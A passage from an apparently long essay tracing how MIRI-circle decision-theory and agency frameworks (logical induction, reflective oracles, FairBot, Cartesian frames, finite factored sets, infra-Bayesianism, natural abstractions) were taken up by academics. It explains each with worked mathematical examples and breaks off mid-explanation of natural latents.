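This weakens an old argument for probability theory. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that anyone whose odds break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker who knows a theorem that the bettor doesn't can also make a sure profit, so meeting their standard requires knowing all of logic. A logical inductor can lose some bets this way, as long as no quick betting method can win an unlimited amount from it.

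A logical inductor's prices must settle down. If the price of an unproved statement kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could make unlimited profit by repeatedly buying one share at 40 and selling it at 60, while never risking more than the first 40 cents. Or suppose the inductor kept pricing the statement "this digit of π is 7" at 20 cents for ever more distant digits. If one such digit in ten is a 7 and no quick method predicts which, a trader who sold one share per digit would collect $200 over a thousand digits and pay out about $100, so the price must approach 10 cents.

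Logical inductors also handle statements about themselves. One example is a statement that is true exactly when its own price on day *n* is below 50 cents. A low price makes it true, and so worth a dollar, while a high price makes it worthless. The prices of such statements approach 50 cents as *n* grows. A logical inductor also comes to approximately trust its future beliefs, which avoids some of the problems that Gödel's theorems cause for programs that rely on proof alone.

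In 2017, Garrabrant and colleagues presented a short version of their logical induction paper at the conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK). It lists twelve requirements for good reasoning about unproved statements and traces most of them to earlier writers, including the statistician I. J. Good in 1950 and the philosopher Ian Hacking in 1967. Logical inductors meet all twelve, although the definition demands only two: that a computer can carry out the method and that quick betting strategies cannot exploit it. From these references, a philosopher who had never heard of MIRI could see which old questions the theorem addressed. The proofs didn't fit in the short version, so a reader who wanted to check them needed the preprint, which is more than 120 pages long.

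### Mathematicians discuss it on a blog

Some mathematicians learned about logical induction from a blog, well before the conference. In the month the preprint appeared, Yuan (2016) explained it in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, a post on The n-Category Café, a group blog that mathematicians write and read. Yuan already knew some of MIRI's work, having commented on an earlier paper from the same circle, but he wrote the post for mathematicians. He began with probability assignments that obey all of logic, compared a theorem about them with a standard theorem of analysis, and then explained why this ideal is unrealistic for anyone who has not computed the digits of π. He hoped that logical induction might eventually clarify the informal probabilistic arguments that number theorists use, such as those for the conjecture that there are no Fermat primes beyond the known ones.

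The post drew 25 comments, and the discussion was technical. One commenter asked how the algorithm works, and Oscar Cunningham explained it. The algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one large trader, which makes a profit if any of them does. Every trader must respond continuously to prices, so it can't switch abruptly from buying to selling when a price passes, say, 60 cents. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that there is some set of prices at which the large trader buys and sells nothing. The algorithm searches for those prices and announces them. Forecasting researchers already had a related technique called defensive forecasting.

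David Corfield, a philosopher who had written a book chapter on degrees of belief in mathematics, made the most substantial criticism. He was interested in what gives a mathematician a reasoned belief in a conjecture, and thought analogy was central to it. In one of his examples, someone is 50 percent sure of a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off. If the height is zero, the surface is a flat ring, whose area she already knows, and a friend points out that her formula gives the right answer there too. Suppose she had put the chance that the formula was wrong but still passed this test at 10 percent. Her confidence should now be

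0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 83 percent.

She has learned only that her formula agrees with what she already knew about rings. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, and Garrabrant and colleagues conceded that they didn't know whether logical inductors handle it well. Corfield also noted that they offered little hope of directing the algorithm toward evidence on a chosen conjecture.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, replied that a logical inductor does learn analogies of a certain kind. If a fast program can write out two lists of hard statements, and the statements in matching positions are usually both true or both false, the probabilities it assigns to one list will come to reflect those it assigns to the other. Michael Shulman, a mathematician, found this philosophically interesting but doubted that many real analogies take the form of two matching lists. He seems right.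 Euler treated sin(*x*)/*x* like a polynomial more than a century before anyone had the theory that justified it, and it is hard to say what the two lists would have been. Yuan answered that the paper concerns how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power should think, and that how mathematicians do think is probably a question for cognitive science.

Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, pointed to a related proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, and the mathematical physicist John Baez suggested reading economists' work on bounded rationality. Soares replied to Baez with seven references. This was more expert attention than most conference papers get, and it came within nine days. The website had no peer review, but it had an audience of mathematicians and a writer who used their vocabulary. Building on a theorem, however, takes an academic months, much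 longer than the evening it takes to comment on one.

In February 2018, Adrià Garriga Alonso gave a talk at Cambridge University's engineering department on the algorithm by Garrabrant and colleagues. The talk was part of a seminar series on AI safety, so its audience probably already had a reason to be interested.

### From beliefs to choices

Logical induction may have spread slowly partly because it is hard to use. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm uses computing power inefficiently, makes no decisions and has its good properties only in the long run. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda co-written by their colleague Andrew Critch, added that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation it will need. A computer scientist would need both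 to predict how a real system will behave.

The most developed extension of logical induction covers decisions, which the original theory left out. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that faces a series of choices. It was presented at TARK, where the short paper on logical induction had appeared six years earlier. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, a professor known for his work on game theory in computer science, were at Carnegie Mellon University, and Demski was at MIRI.

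Oesterheld and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly makes a choice and estimates its reward. The agent also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. They call the agent rational if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed the rewards it gets, on average, in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations, and may keep rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promises. The hypotheses play much the same role as the traders in logical induction, and they are limited, following Garrabrant and colleagues, to what a computer can work out quickly.

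They illustrated this with a choice between a known sum *x*, which varies from round to round, and a distant binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0. One hypothesis always recommends the known sum and promises exactly *x*. That promise is always met, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least *x*. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises slightly under 1/2. If nobody can predict the digits, they pay at least that much on average, so the estimate must also approach at least 1/2. Because the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn the larger of the two amounts on average. It can do this only by taking the digit when *x* is below 1/2 and the known sum when *x* is above. If *x* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the agent will average 0.625 per round, compared with 0.5 for always taking the same option.

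The theory also covers choices that an agent who knows all of logic cannot make without contradiction. Suppose option A pays 1/2, and option B pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses A in this problem, and 0 otherwise. If an agent knew which option it would choose, it would know that the other was better and choose that instead, which is a contradiction. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent learns to take A and expect 1/2, because A always pays 1/2 and B pays nothing whenever the agent takes it. The same circularity arises in game theory whenever players try to predict each other, and Oesterheld and colleagues also characterized the strategies that two of their agents can settle on.

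This paper is a success for logical induction, which led a leading computer scientist and his student to work on a closely related theory. But it would count as inside uptake under the stricter definition of outside share, since Demski co-wrote it and had commented on the original logical induction paper. The refereed short version had been available for six years by then and seems to have led to little on its own.

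### Players who have to predict each other

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied two players in a game that repeats forever. Each player starts with beliefs about the other's strategy, updates them after every round and does whatever is best according to those beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that such players will eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, so neither could gain much by changing strategy alone. The theorem requires each player to give some positive probability to the strategy that the other is really using, a condition they called a grain of truth.

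The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about which strategies in the set other players will use. The difficulty appears if each player considers every strategy that a computer can carry out. To find the best response, a player must weigh all of these programs, including some that never finish, and no computer can do this exactly. A player who responds perfectly is therefore using a strategy that the other player had ruled out. Adding that strategy to the set doesn't solve the problem, because the best response to the larger set requires even more computing power and again falls outside it.

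*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example, for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, of a set of strategies that contains a best response to any beliefs about its members. Every strategy in the set cooperates until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. But if the set also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may lie outside it. Only small examples like this were known in 2016. Game theorists had proved several impossibility results, and Marcus Hutter, who created AIXI, a well-known mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, had listed the grain of truth problem as an open question in 2009.

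The solution uses a reflective oracle, a device that Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015. It answers questions of the form "Does program *T* output 1 with a probability greater than *p*?" The program may use random numbers and consult the oracle, even about itself. To avoid contradictions, the oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly *p*. For example, a program could ask whether it outputs 1 more than half the time and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong, and always answering no would fail in the same way. If the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so a random answer is allowed.

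A player can use the oracle to find a best response. Suppose that, given her beliefs, one move is worth 0.7 and another 0.4. She writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(0.7 − 0.4 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.65

and asks whether this exceeds 1/2. If the answer is yes, she makes the first move. If the moves are equally good, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm. So a player with access to the oracle can best respond to beliefs about all other players with access to it, and her own strategy belongs to the set that those players consider.

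No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues described a procedure whose answers gradually settle on those of one such oracle, though nobody can tell when they have settled.

They also found that a grain of truth is not enough when players don't know what game they are in. In their example, two players each show one side of a coin, and the first wins if the sides match. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two rounds in three. The second could win every round by showing the opposite side each time. But if she starts out nearly certain that showing tails would end all her future rewards, she will never try it. Leike and colleagues avoided this with Thompson sampling, in which a player picks one possible environment at random according to her current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the real one, and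 then picks again. This makes her explore enough to learn, and players who all do it approach a Nash equilibrium.

Jan Leike came from the research group that had put the problem on its list, at the Australian National University, where Hutter was his doctoral supervisor. Taylor and Fallenstein were at MIRI and brought the oracle. Because of this collaboration, the paper includes a small dictionary that pairs terms from machine learning with those of game theory, such as "stochastic policy" with "mixed strategy" and "reward" with "payoff". Leike discussed the result at greater length in his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

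### Nine years later

The 2016 paper had nearly everything that a critic of forum publishing could want: a refereed conference, a famous open problem, an academic co-author and a clear introduction. But the fullest follow-up, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), shared two of its four authors, Leike and Taylor, with the 2016 paper. Its first author, Cole Wyeth, was at the University of Waterloo and had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks from AI.

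Wyeth and colleagues reported that the earlier paper by Leike and colleagues had not stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem fully correctly. Kalai and Lehrer had asked about players who always do what is best given their beliefs, while Leike and colleagues had concentrated on players who use Thompson sampling. Wyeth and colleagues supplied the missing statement and proof. They also explained in detail why their result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems. One theorem assumes that every randomizing strategy has a deterministic counterpart in the same set, but with a reflective oracle some strategies have none. Another applies when tiny random amounts are added to every payoff. Exact ties between moves then almost never occur, so players have no reason to randomize. Wyeth and colleagues allow only a countable list of games, which excludes arbitrary changes of this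 sort, and the oracle can make two moves exactly equal in value.

The referees who accepted the 2016 paper either missed the problem or did not consider it serious. If many game theorists had been using the theorem, one of them might well have corrected it before 2025.

Wyeth and colleagues also found a new use for reflective oracles in agents that predict their own actions. Some learning algorithms save time by predicting what they will do next instead of planning every future step. In 2023, researchers including Hutter proposed an extreme version, an agent that predicts its own actions and never plans, but they assumed without proof that its behavior could belong to the set of strategies it considers. Reflective oracles supply a set for which this holds. The weakest point is the assumption that all players share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues found this hard to justify for people in general,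 but more reasonable for an agent that predicts itself and perhaps for members of a common culture.

A much larger group at Google adopted the framework in the same year. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) addressed a practical problem in machine learning. Standard methods assume that an agent's surroundings follow fixed rules, but this assumption fails when the surroundings include other agents that are also learning, and each agent has to predict others that are predicting it. Meulemans and colleagues proposed agents that treat themselves as part of the world and predict their own actions along with everything else. They credited this view to the preprint of Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency*.

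An agent of this kind can treat its own choice as evidence about similar agents. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a player who defects alone gets 3 and the other gets 0. If an agent believes that its opponent will make the same choice with probability *r*, the expected payoffs are:

cooperate: 2*r*

defect: *r* + 3(1 − *r*) = 3 − 2*r*

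Cooperation is better when *r* is above 3/4. Meulemans and colleagues describe this as evidential reasoning and cite Spohn and other philosophers in its defense. They also give a reason to expect similarity. Their agents consider simpler worlds more likely, and a world in which two agents run nearly the same program has a shorter description than one in which they have nothing in common.

All of this depends on the agents giving some probability to the world they are really in, which is the grain of truth problem again. Meulemans and colleagues solved it with reflective oracles, which they called a "landmark mathematical construction". None of the paper's thirteen authors was at MIRI, and most worked at Google. This is the strongest case of outside uptake among the three frameworks, although Hutter was also an author. He had known about the grain of truth problem since at least 2009 and had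 supervised a student who helped solve it, so the group may well have learned of the idea through him. The published solution may also have been enough on its own, since anyone searching the literature on the problem would have found it.

### Cooperation by proof

For about thirty years before MIRI's circle took up the subject, game theorists had been writing about programs that read each other's code. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In the 1980s, R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard separately described a program that cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies of it cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz reproduced the result in 2004 and called such a pair a program equilibrium. Other researchers then extended the idea to more players and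 other games.

The weakness of these programs is that they cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), a preprint by Critch, points out that adding a comment to one program's code makes the two defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Running the opponent's program to see what it does doesn't help either, because two programs that run each other will never finish.

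In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied a program, FairBot, that looks for a proof instead. FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the usual axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's and mutual defection seems equally consistent. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955: if arithmetic can prove that "*S* is provable" implies *S*, then it can prove *S*.

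Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, let *B* be the statement that the second does, and let □ mean "arithmetic can prove that". Arithmetic can then prove each of the following steps:

1. □*A* implies *B*, and □*B* implies *A*. This is how the programs work.
2. So if □*A* and □*B* both hold, *A* and *B* are both true.
3. □(*A* and *B*) implies both □*A* and □*B*, because a proof that both programs cooperate is also a proof that each one does.
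4. So □(*A* and *B*) implies *A* and *B*.

Löb's theorem now applies to the statement "*A* and *B*", so arithmetic can prove that both programs cooperate. Each program finds a proof and cooperates.

The two programs need not share any code or even a programming language, and they can use different systems of axioms, within limits. Assuming that arithmetic proves no falsehoods, no opponent can take advantage of a FairBot, because it cooperates only after proving that the opponent will too. With the payoffs above, an opponent therefore gets 2 if FairBot cooperates and at most 1 if it doesn't. Another FairBot gets 2, the most any opponent can get, so two FairBots form a program equilibrium.

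Barasz and colleagues thought FairBot too generous because it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could safely defect. Their PrudentBot requires a second proof, that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It has to look for this proof in a system slightly stronger than arithmetic, because proving that FairBot defects against a program that always defects requires the consistency of arithmetic, which arithmetic itself can't prove. With the stronger system, PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the program that always cooperates.

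Forum discussion contributed to this work. Vladimir Slepnev first proved that two FairBots cooperate, in a draft he never formally published, and Barasz and colleagues reproduced his proof with permission. They thanked LessWrong readers for comments, as well as Yuan, who later wrote about logical induction for mathematicians. The philosophical debate about Newcomb's problem had inspired their work, but a reader could accept the theorem without accepting functional decision theory or caring about AI risk. They presented their result as an improvement on program equilibrium and discussed the earlier papers in some detail.

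A version of the paper appeared at a workshop of the 2014 AAAI conference. Its programs could search for proofs forever, which left an important gap for computer scientists. Barasz and colleagues wrote that logicians knew versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and that their results would carry over. Critch worked this out in his 2016 preprint, showing that programs that stop searching after a fixed amount of work also cooperate, as long as the limit is high enough. He hoped to interest both game theorists and logicians.

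Critch published his paper as sole author in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. Its title described the theorem as a "generalization of Löb's theorem" and the application as "open-source game theory", so a logician could tell from it what was new. A researcher from MIRI's circle could therefore publish in a leading logic journal without a co-author when the result was a theorem that logicians recognized as part of their field. Collaboration came later, in 2022, when Critch released another paper on the subject with Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, AI researchers at Berkeley.

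Others have since treated cooperation by proof as one approach among several. Oesterheld proposed a program that usually runs its opponent and copies it, but some of the time, say 5 percent, cooperates without running it. At that rate, two such programs run each other about 20 levels deep on average before stopping, so they avoid an endless loop. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) finds that programs of this type can also cooperate with programs that search for proofs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), on agents that respond to each other's strategies, derives FairBot's cooperation from Löb's theorem in an appendix. Meulemans and colleagues cite both Barasz and Critch among earlier work on agents that cooperate because they are similar.

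### An old problem, a short result and the right colleague

All three frameworks addressed problems that academics had already named but not completely solved, as did some less successful work. "Uniform Coherence" addressed an equally old problem but did not much impress Open Philanthropy's reviewers. An existing problem gives specialists a reason to read a paper and a standard for judging it, but they still have to think the answer is good.

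Short results seem to have spread more easily. FairBot's cooperation takes a few lines to prove, so a paper on another topic can include the proof in an appendix. The definition of a reflective oracle has two conditions, and a researcher can use the oracle without repeating the proof that it exists. Logical induction also has a short definition, but most of its value lies in a long list of consequences, and its algorithm is too slow for practical use. This may explain why mathematicians found it interesting to discuss but few people have built on it, even though MIRI considered it a bigger achievement than the other two.

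An academic co-author helped but was not essential. Critch published alone, and the preprint on cooperation by proof drew on an active academic literature without help from any of the economists who had started it. The evidence that personal connections mattered is stronger for later use than for first publication. Demski linked logical induction to the work at Carnegie Mellon, and Hutter contributed to both of the large 2025 papers on reflective oracles. With so few cases, one active person can make a framework look much more widely adopted than it is. If Hutter had worked on something else, the record of reflective oracles since 2016 might look much like that of logical induction.

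## Frameworks that stayed on the forums or reached papers late

Cartesian frames, finite factored sets, infra-Bayesianism and natural abstractions began as series of posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Papers followed four months to five years later. Each framework overlaps with a subject that academics already study.

| Framework | First posts | First preprint | Related academic work |
|---|---|---|---|
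| Cartesian frames | October 2020 | September 2021 | Chu spaces, decision theory |
| Finite factored sets | May 2021 | September 2021 | Judea Pearl's causal graphs |
| Infra-Bayesianism | August 2020 | May 2024 | Imprecise probability, maxmin expected utility |
| Natural abstractions | 2020 | September 2025 | Information theory, research on what neural networks learn |

### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant began posting about Cartesian frames on 23 October 2020, the day MIRI's *October 2020 Newsletter* announced the series. In the first post, *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, he complained that traditional models of agency treat the boundary between agent and environment as given and allow only one way of dividing the world into variables.

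A Cartesian frame has three parts: an agent's options, the possible states of its environment, and a rule that assigns a possible world to each pair. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives the example of a driver choosing a road, with numbers representing how much she likes each outcome.

| | Rain | Clouds | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

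This is an ordinary decision table, and the theory adds ways to simplify and compare such tables. Suppose we care only about whether the driver arrives on time, and she is late only if she takes the seaside road in the rain. The columns for clouds and sun then become identical, and the theory lets us merge them.

Now suppose she discovers a country road that is worth 6 in any weather. A morphism connects the old table to the new one. It matches each old option *a* with a new option *g*(*a*), and each new state of the environment *f* with an old state *h*(*f*), so that

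outcome of *a* in *h*(*f*) = outcome of *g*(*a*) in *f*.

Here the seaside road, the highway and each kind of weather match themselves. The same two tables also describe a driver who knows all three roads and promises not to take the country road. Garrabrant and his co-authors treat the driver after the promise as a subagent of the driver before it. They also treat a sales department as a subagent of its corporation.

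Mathematicians have studied Cartesian frames since the 1970s under the name Chu spaces. "Cartesian Frames" (2021) describes them as "exactly Chu spaces", so its new contribution is to interpret the rows as an agent's choices.

Garrabrant wrote the paper for philosophers, with two academic philosophers, Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild. They connected the theory to Leonard Savage's problem of small worlds, which asks whether the best act in a simplified description of a decision is still the best in a more detailed one. They also discussed whether rational people can form an irrational group. Some philosophers have studied this by asking whether every member of the group succeeds. Cartesian frames instead combine the members into one agent with its own options, so the same standard of rationality applies to the group and to each person.

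The paper had academic co-authors and used philosophers' vocabulary, which should have helped if writing style or a lack of personal connections was the main obstacle. Yet no line of academic work like the one on reflective oracles seems to have followed in five years, which is long enough to expect some response. The kind of contribution may explain this. Garrabrant and his co-authors expected the theory to "pay philosophical rent" but didn't use it to solve any of the problems they mentioned, so philosophers would have had to find the first application themselves. Mathematicians already had Chu spaces. Venue may still have played a part, since the paper was a preprint that covered only a fragment of the theory and referred readers to the Alignment Forum for the rest.

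### Finite factored sets

Seven months after the first post on Cartesian frames, Garrabrant introduced finite factored sets, a theory of time and independence. He found it "roughly as technically interesting as logical induction", according to the announcement *This Sunday, 12PM PT*. He had already presented it at the Topos Institute, a research center for applied category theory. His main post, *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), has 95 comments.

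Two coin flips are enough to show how the theory works. There are four possible worlds: both heads, both tails, and the two mixed results. A factorization is a set of variables whose values can combine freely, with each combination picking out exactly one world. "First coin" and "second coin" form a factorization. The history of any variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it:

history of the first coin = {first coin}

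history of the second coin = {second coin}

history of "the coins match" = {first coin, second coin}

Garrabrant calls two variables orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common, so the two coins are orthogonal. One variable comes before another if its history is part, but not all, of the other's history, so whether the coins match comes after each coin. "After" here means that any set of factors that determines whether the coins match also determines each coin, without any reference to time.

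Orthogonality is stricter than statistical independence. If both coins are fair, learning that the first landed heads leaves the chance that they match at 50 percent, even though the match depends on that coin. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Factored space models*, a later restatement of the theory, that this independence depends on the exact probabilities. If the second coin lands heads 51 percent of the time, the chance of a match is 51 percent when the first lands heads and 49 percent when it lands tails. (Their example makes the first coin unfair instead, so the match is no longer independent of the second.) The two coins stay independent whatever their biases. The main theorem of the original paper, *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, states that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution that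 keeps the factors independent. It also covers independence given a third variable.

The theory can also run in the other direction, from probabilities to time. The four worlds have other factorizations, including one whose factors are the first coin and whether the coins match. Imagine that someone flips a coin that lands heads 30 percent of the time, then places a second coin beside it, copying the first with probability 0.9 and reversing it otherwise. The probabilities are:

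| | Second coin heads | Second coin tails |
|---|---|---|
| First coin heads | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| First coin tails | 0.07 | 0.63 |

The coins match 90 percent of the time whether the first lands heads or tails, so matching is independent of the first coin. It is not independent of the second coin, because the coins match 79 percent of the time when the second is heads (0.27 ÷ 0.34) and 95 percent when it is tails (0.63 ÷ 0.66).

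If this independence reflects orthogonality and not a numerical accident, Garrabrant can prove that the first coin came before the second. The second coin and the match together determine the first coin, so the first coin's history lies within their combined histories. It shares nothing with the match's history, so it lies within the second coin's. By the same argument, the match's history also lies within the second coin's. Because the match can vary, its history contains at least one factor, which the first coin's history lacks. The first coin's history is therefore only part of the second coin's history.

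Pearl's causal graphs cannot settle this from the two coins alone, because an arrow in either direction would fit their correlation. Pearl's method also begins with a list of variables that someone has chosen. Garrabrant noted that a doctor who has misidentified a symptom may reason from the wrong list. Garrabrant wanted to consider every variable that anyone could define on the possible worlds. But many of these determine one another, as the coins determine the match, and Pearl's basic method handles such cases badly.

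The idea of factorizing a set also seems to have been new to mathematicians. Garrabrant counted the factorizations of sets of different sizes and found 4 for a set with four members, 1,681 for eight and more than 13 million for twelve. He was surprised that this sequence was missing from the standard online encyclopedia of integer sequences, and added it in April 2021.

Finite factored sets offer an unusually clear test of how venue affects spread, because nearly the same text was available on a forum and on arXiv. The sequence page, *Finite Factored Sets*, identifies its section of details and proofs with the preprint. The preprint did not move the discussion to academia. Posts tagged *finite factored sets* include a reader's question on LessWrong in March 2022 about how the theory would represent an intervention, a basic notion in Pearl's theory. In late 2023, Matthias Mayer posted a counterexample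 and then a theorem about extending the theory beyond finite sets. Publishing at a refereed conference might have reached more academics.

The preprint was also hard to connect with other research. Its introduction compares the theory with Pearl's and then reads, "here, we take our leave of Pearl". *Factored space models*, released in December 2024, describes the theory in terms causality researchers would know. "Partitions" become random variables, and "orthogonality" becomes structural independence. Its related work section discusses several earlier attempts to handle variables that determine one another. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues present their main theorem as a generalization of a well-known result about d-separation, the rule for reading independence off a causal graph.

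They also gave a simple case that no causal graph can represent fully. It consists of several measurements, their average, and a noisy quantity equal to the average plus random noise. Once the average is known, the measurements add no information about the noisy quantity, nor does the average once the measurements are known. Any graph that represented both facts would also imply that the noisy quantity is independent of the measurements and the average, which is false.

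Two of the paper's six authors, Leon Lang and Holger Dell, listed only university affiliations, while the other four listed MIRI. Mayer, one of those four, also extended the independence theorem beyond finite sets in *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024). He linked to that preprint on LessWrong only in July 2025, so this time the paper preceded the post. Both papers are less than two years old. If each were cited about four times a year, as logical induction has been, it would have seven or eight citations by now, too few to show whether the new vocabulary has helped. Even if the papers clearly succeeded, it would be unclear whether the writing or the university co-authors were responsible.

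### Infra-Bayesianism

A Bayesian learner can fail badly if the truth is not among its hypotheses. Reflective oracles deal with one version of this problem by enlarging the set of hypotheses. In August 2020, Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, proposed hypotheses that leave part of the world undescribed, starting with the post *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*.

Suppose an agent knows that every second digit in a stream is 0 and knows nothing about the others. A Bayesian must still assign probabilities to the other digits. An infra-Bayesian can use the set of all probability distributions under which every second digit is 0. If *C* is such a set, the agent picks the action *a* with the best worst case:

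value of *a* = the lowest expected utility of *a* under any distribution in *C*.

Economists know this rule as maxmin expected utility, and it explains a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both choices, since the first implies that it is below 1/3 and the second that it is above 1/3. For a prize of $100, the worst-case values are:

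red: $33; black: $0

black or yellow: $67; red or yellow: $33

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published axioms for the rule in 1989. Statisticians call such a set of distributions a credal set and study it in the field of imprecise probability.

Appel and Kosoy's posts build openly on imprecise probability. The short *infra-Bayesianism* page on nLab, a wiki written by mathematicians, explains that their infradistributions generalize credal sets. The extra structure helps with learning. An agent that only updates every distribution in its set may come to prefer an action it had good reason to rule out in advance. In an infradistribution, each distribution has a weight that can shrink and a constant that records what the agent expected to gain in situations its observations have ruled out. This means the agent's later choices can agree with its original plan. The result is a version of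 updateless decision theory, which MIRI's circle had wanted for years.

The posts were hard to read even for people on the forum. *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022) reported remarks that the theory looked interesting but was "quite a formidable body of work to chew through", and provided exercises for learning it. A note on the first post now advises against using the original series as an introduction because its notation is obsolete and it was not written for teaching. The note recommends Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which began in 2025. The theory's developers therefore support the explanation based on writing, at least for the first five years.

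Kosoy came to this work from outside academia. When she discussed the posts on AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, she had spent more than 15 years in software engineering and about five in alignment. She later turned part of the theory into *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), her master's thesis in computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. She thanked her adviser, the machine learning theorist Shai Shalev-Shwartz, particularly for emphasizing the need for examples. MIRI helped fund the work.

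A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. In Kosoy's version, each machine has a set of possible distributions, and an adversary may choose a different one from the set every round. Suppose one machine pays between 40 and 90 cents on average and another always pays 50 cents. The best guaranteed average is 50 cents, and the gambler's regret after *n* rounds is

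regret = 0.50 × *n* − total winnings.

The gambler learns successfully if regret grows more slowly than *n*. If it grows like the square root of *n*, for example, the average regret per round is ten times smaller after 10,000 rounds than after 100. A learning theorist can judge such a result without knowing alignment or updateless decision theory.

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy extended this approach to problems where actions also change the agent's situation. They cited a textbook on imprecise probability and recent work in learning theory on how much data an agent needs to make good decisions. The paper covers much less than the forum posts but is much easier to place in an existing field.

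Other papers have begun to build on the theory. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the 2020 posts and Gelb's introduction alongside standard works on robust control. The result in its title is unsurprising, since infra-Bayesian agents aim for the best worst-case outcome, but the paper moves the theory toward working software. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (October 2026) cites Kosoy's research agenda from the Alignment Forum as well as her thesis and later papers. It also cites Oesterheld's article on program equilibrium and a well-known statement of research priorities for AI safety, so its authors probably already knew the alignment literature.

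The choice of subject does little to explain the slow start, because maxmin expected utility and imprecise probability are established subjects. The writing is a better explanation, but Kosoy changed the writing, the academic format and her own position at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The thesis is two and a half years old, and the paper with Appel is a year and a half old. They may have prompted the recent work, but it is too early to tell whether learning theorists with no interest in alignment will join in.

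### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, proposed that many kinds of minds will form the same concepts because the world makes some summaries more useful than others. If he is right, an AI system might have internal concepts that correspond to human ones, which people could find and use to specify goals. *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, a guide to his many posts on the idea, covers work dating back to a 2020 series on abstraction.

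The current theory centers on natural latents. A latent variable is something that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. Take two distant regions of a gas that has settled to an even temperature. The temperature is a natural latent for the two regions because it meets two conditions:

1. *Mediation.* Once we know the temperature, the molecules in one region tell us nothing more about those in the other.
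2. *Redundancy.* Either region alone is enough to work out the temperature.

If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the states of the two regions and Λ is the latent variable, mediation means that

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ).

Redundancy means that the uncertainty about Λ after seeing either region alone, H(Λ | *X*₁) or H(Λ | *X*₂), is close to zero.

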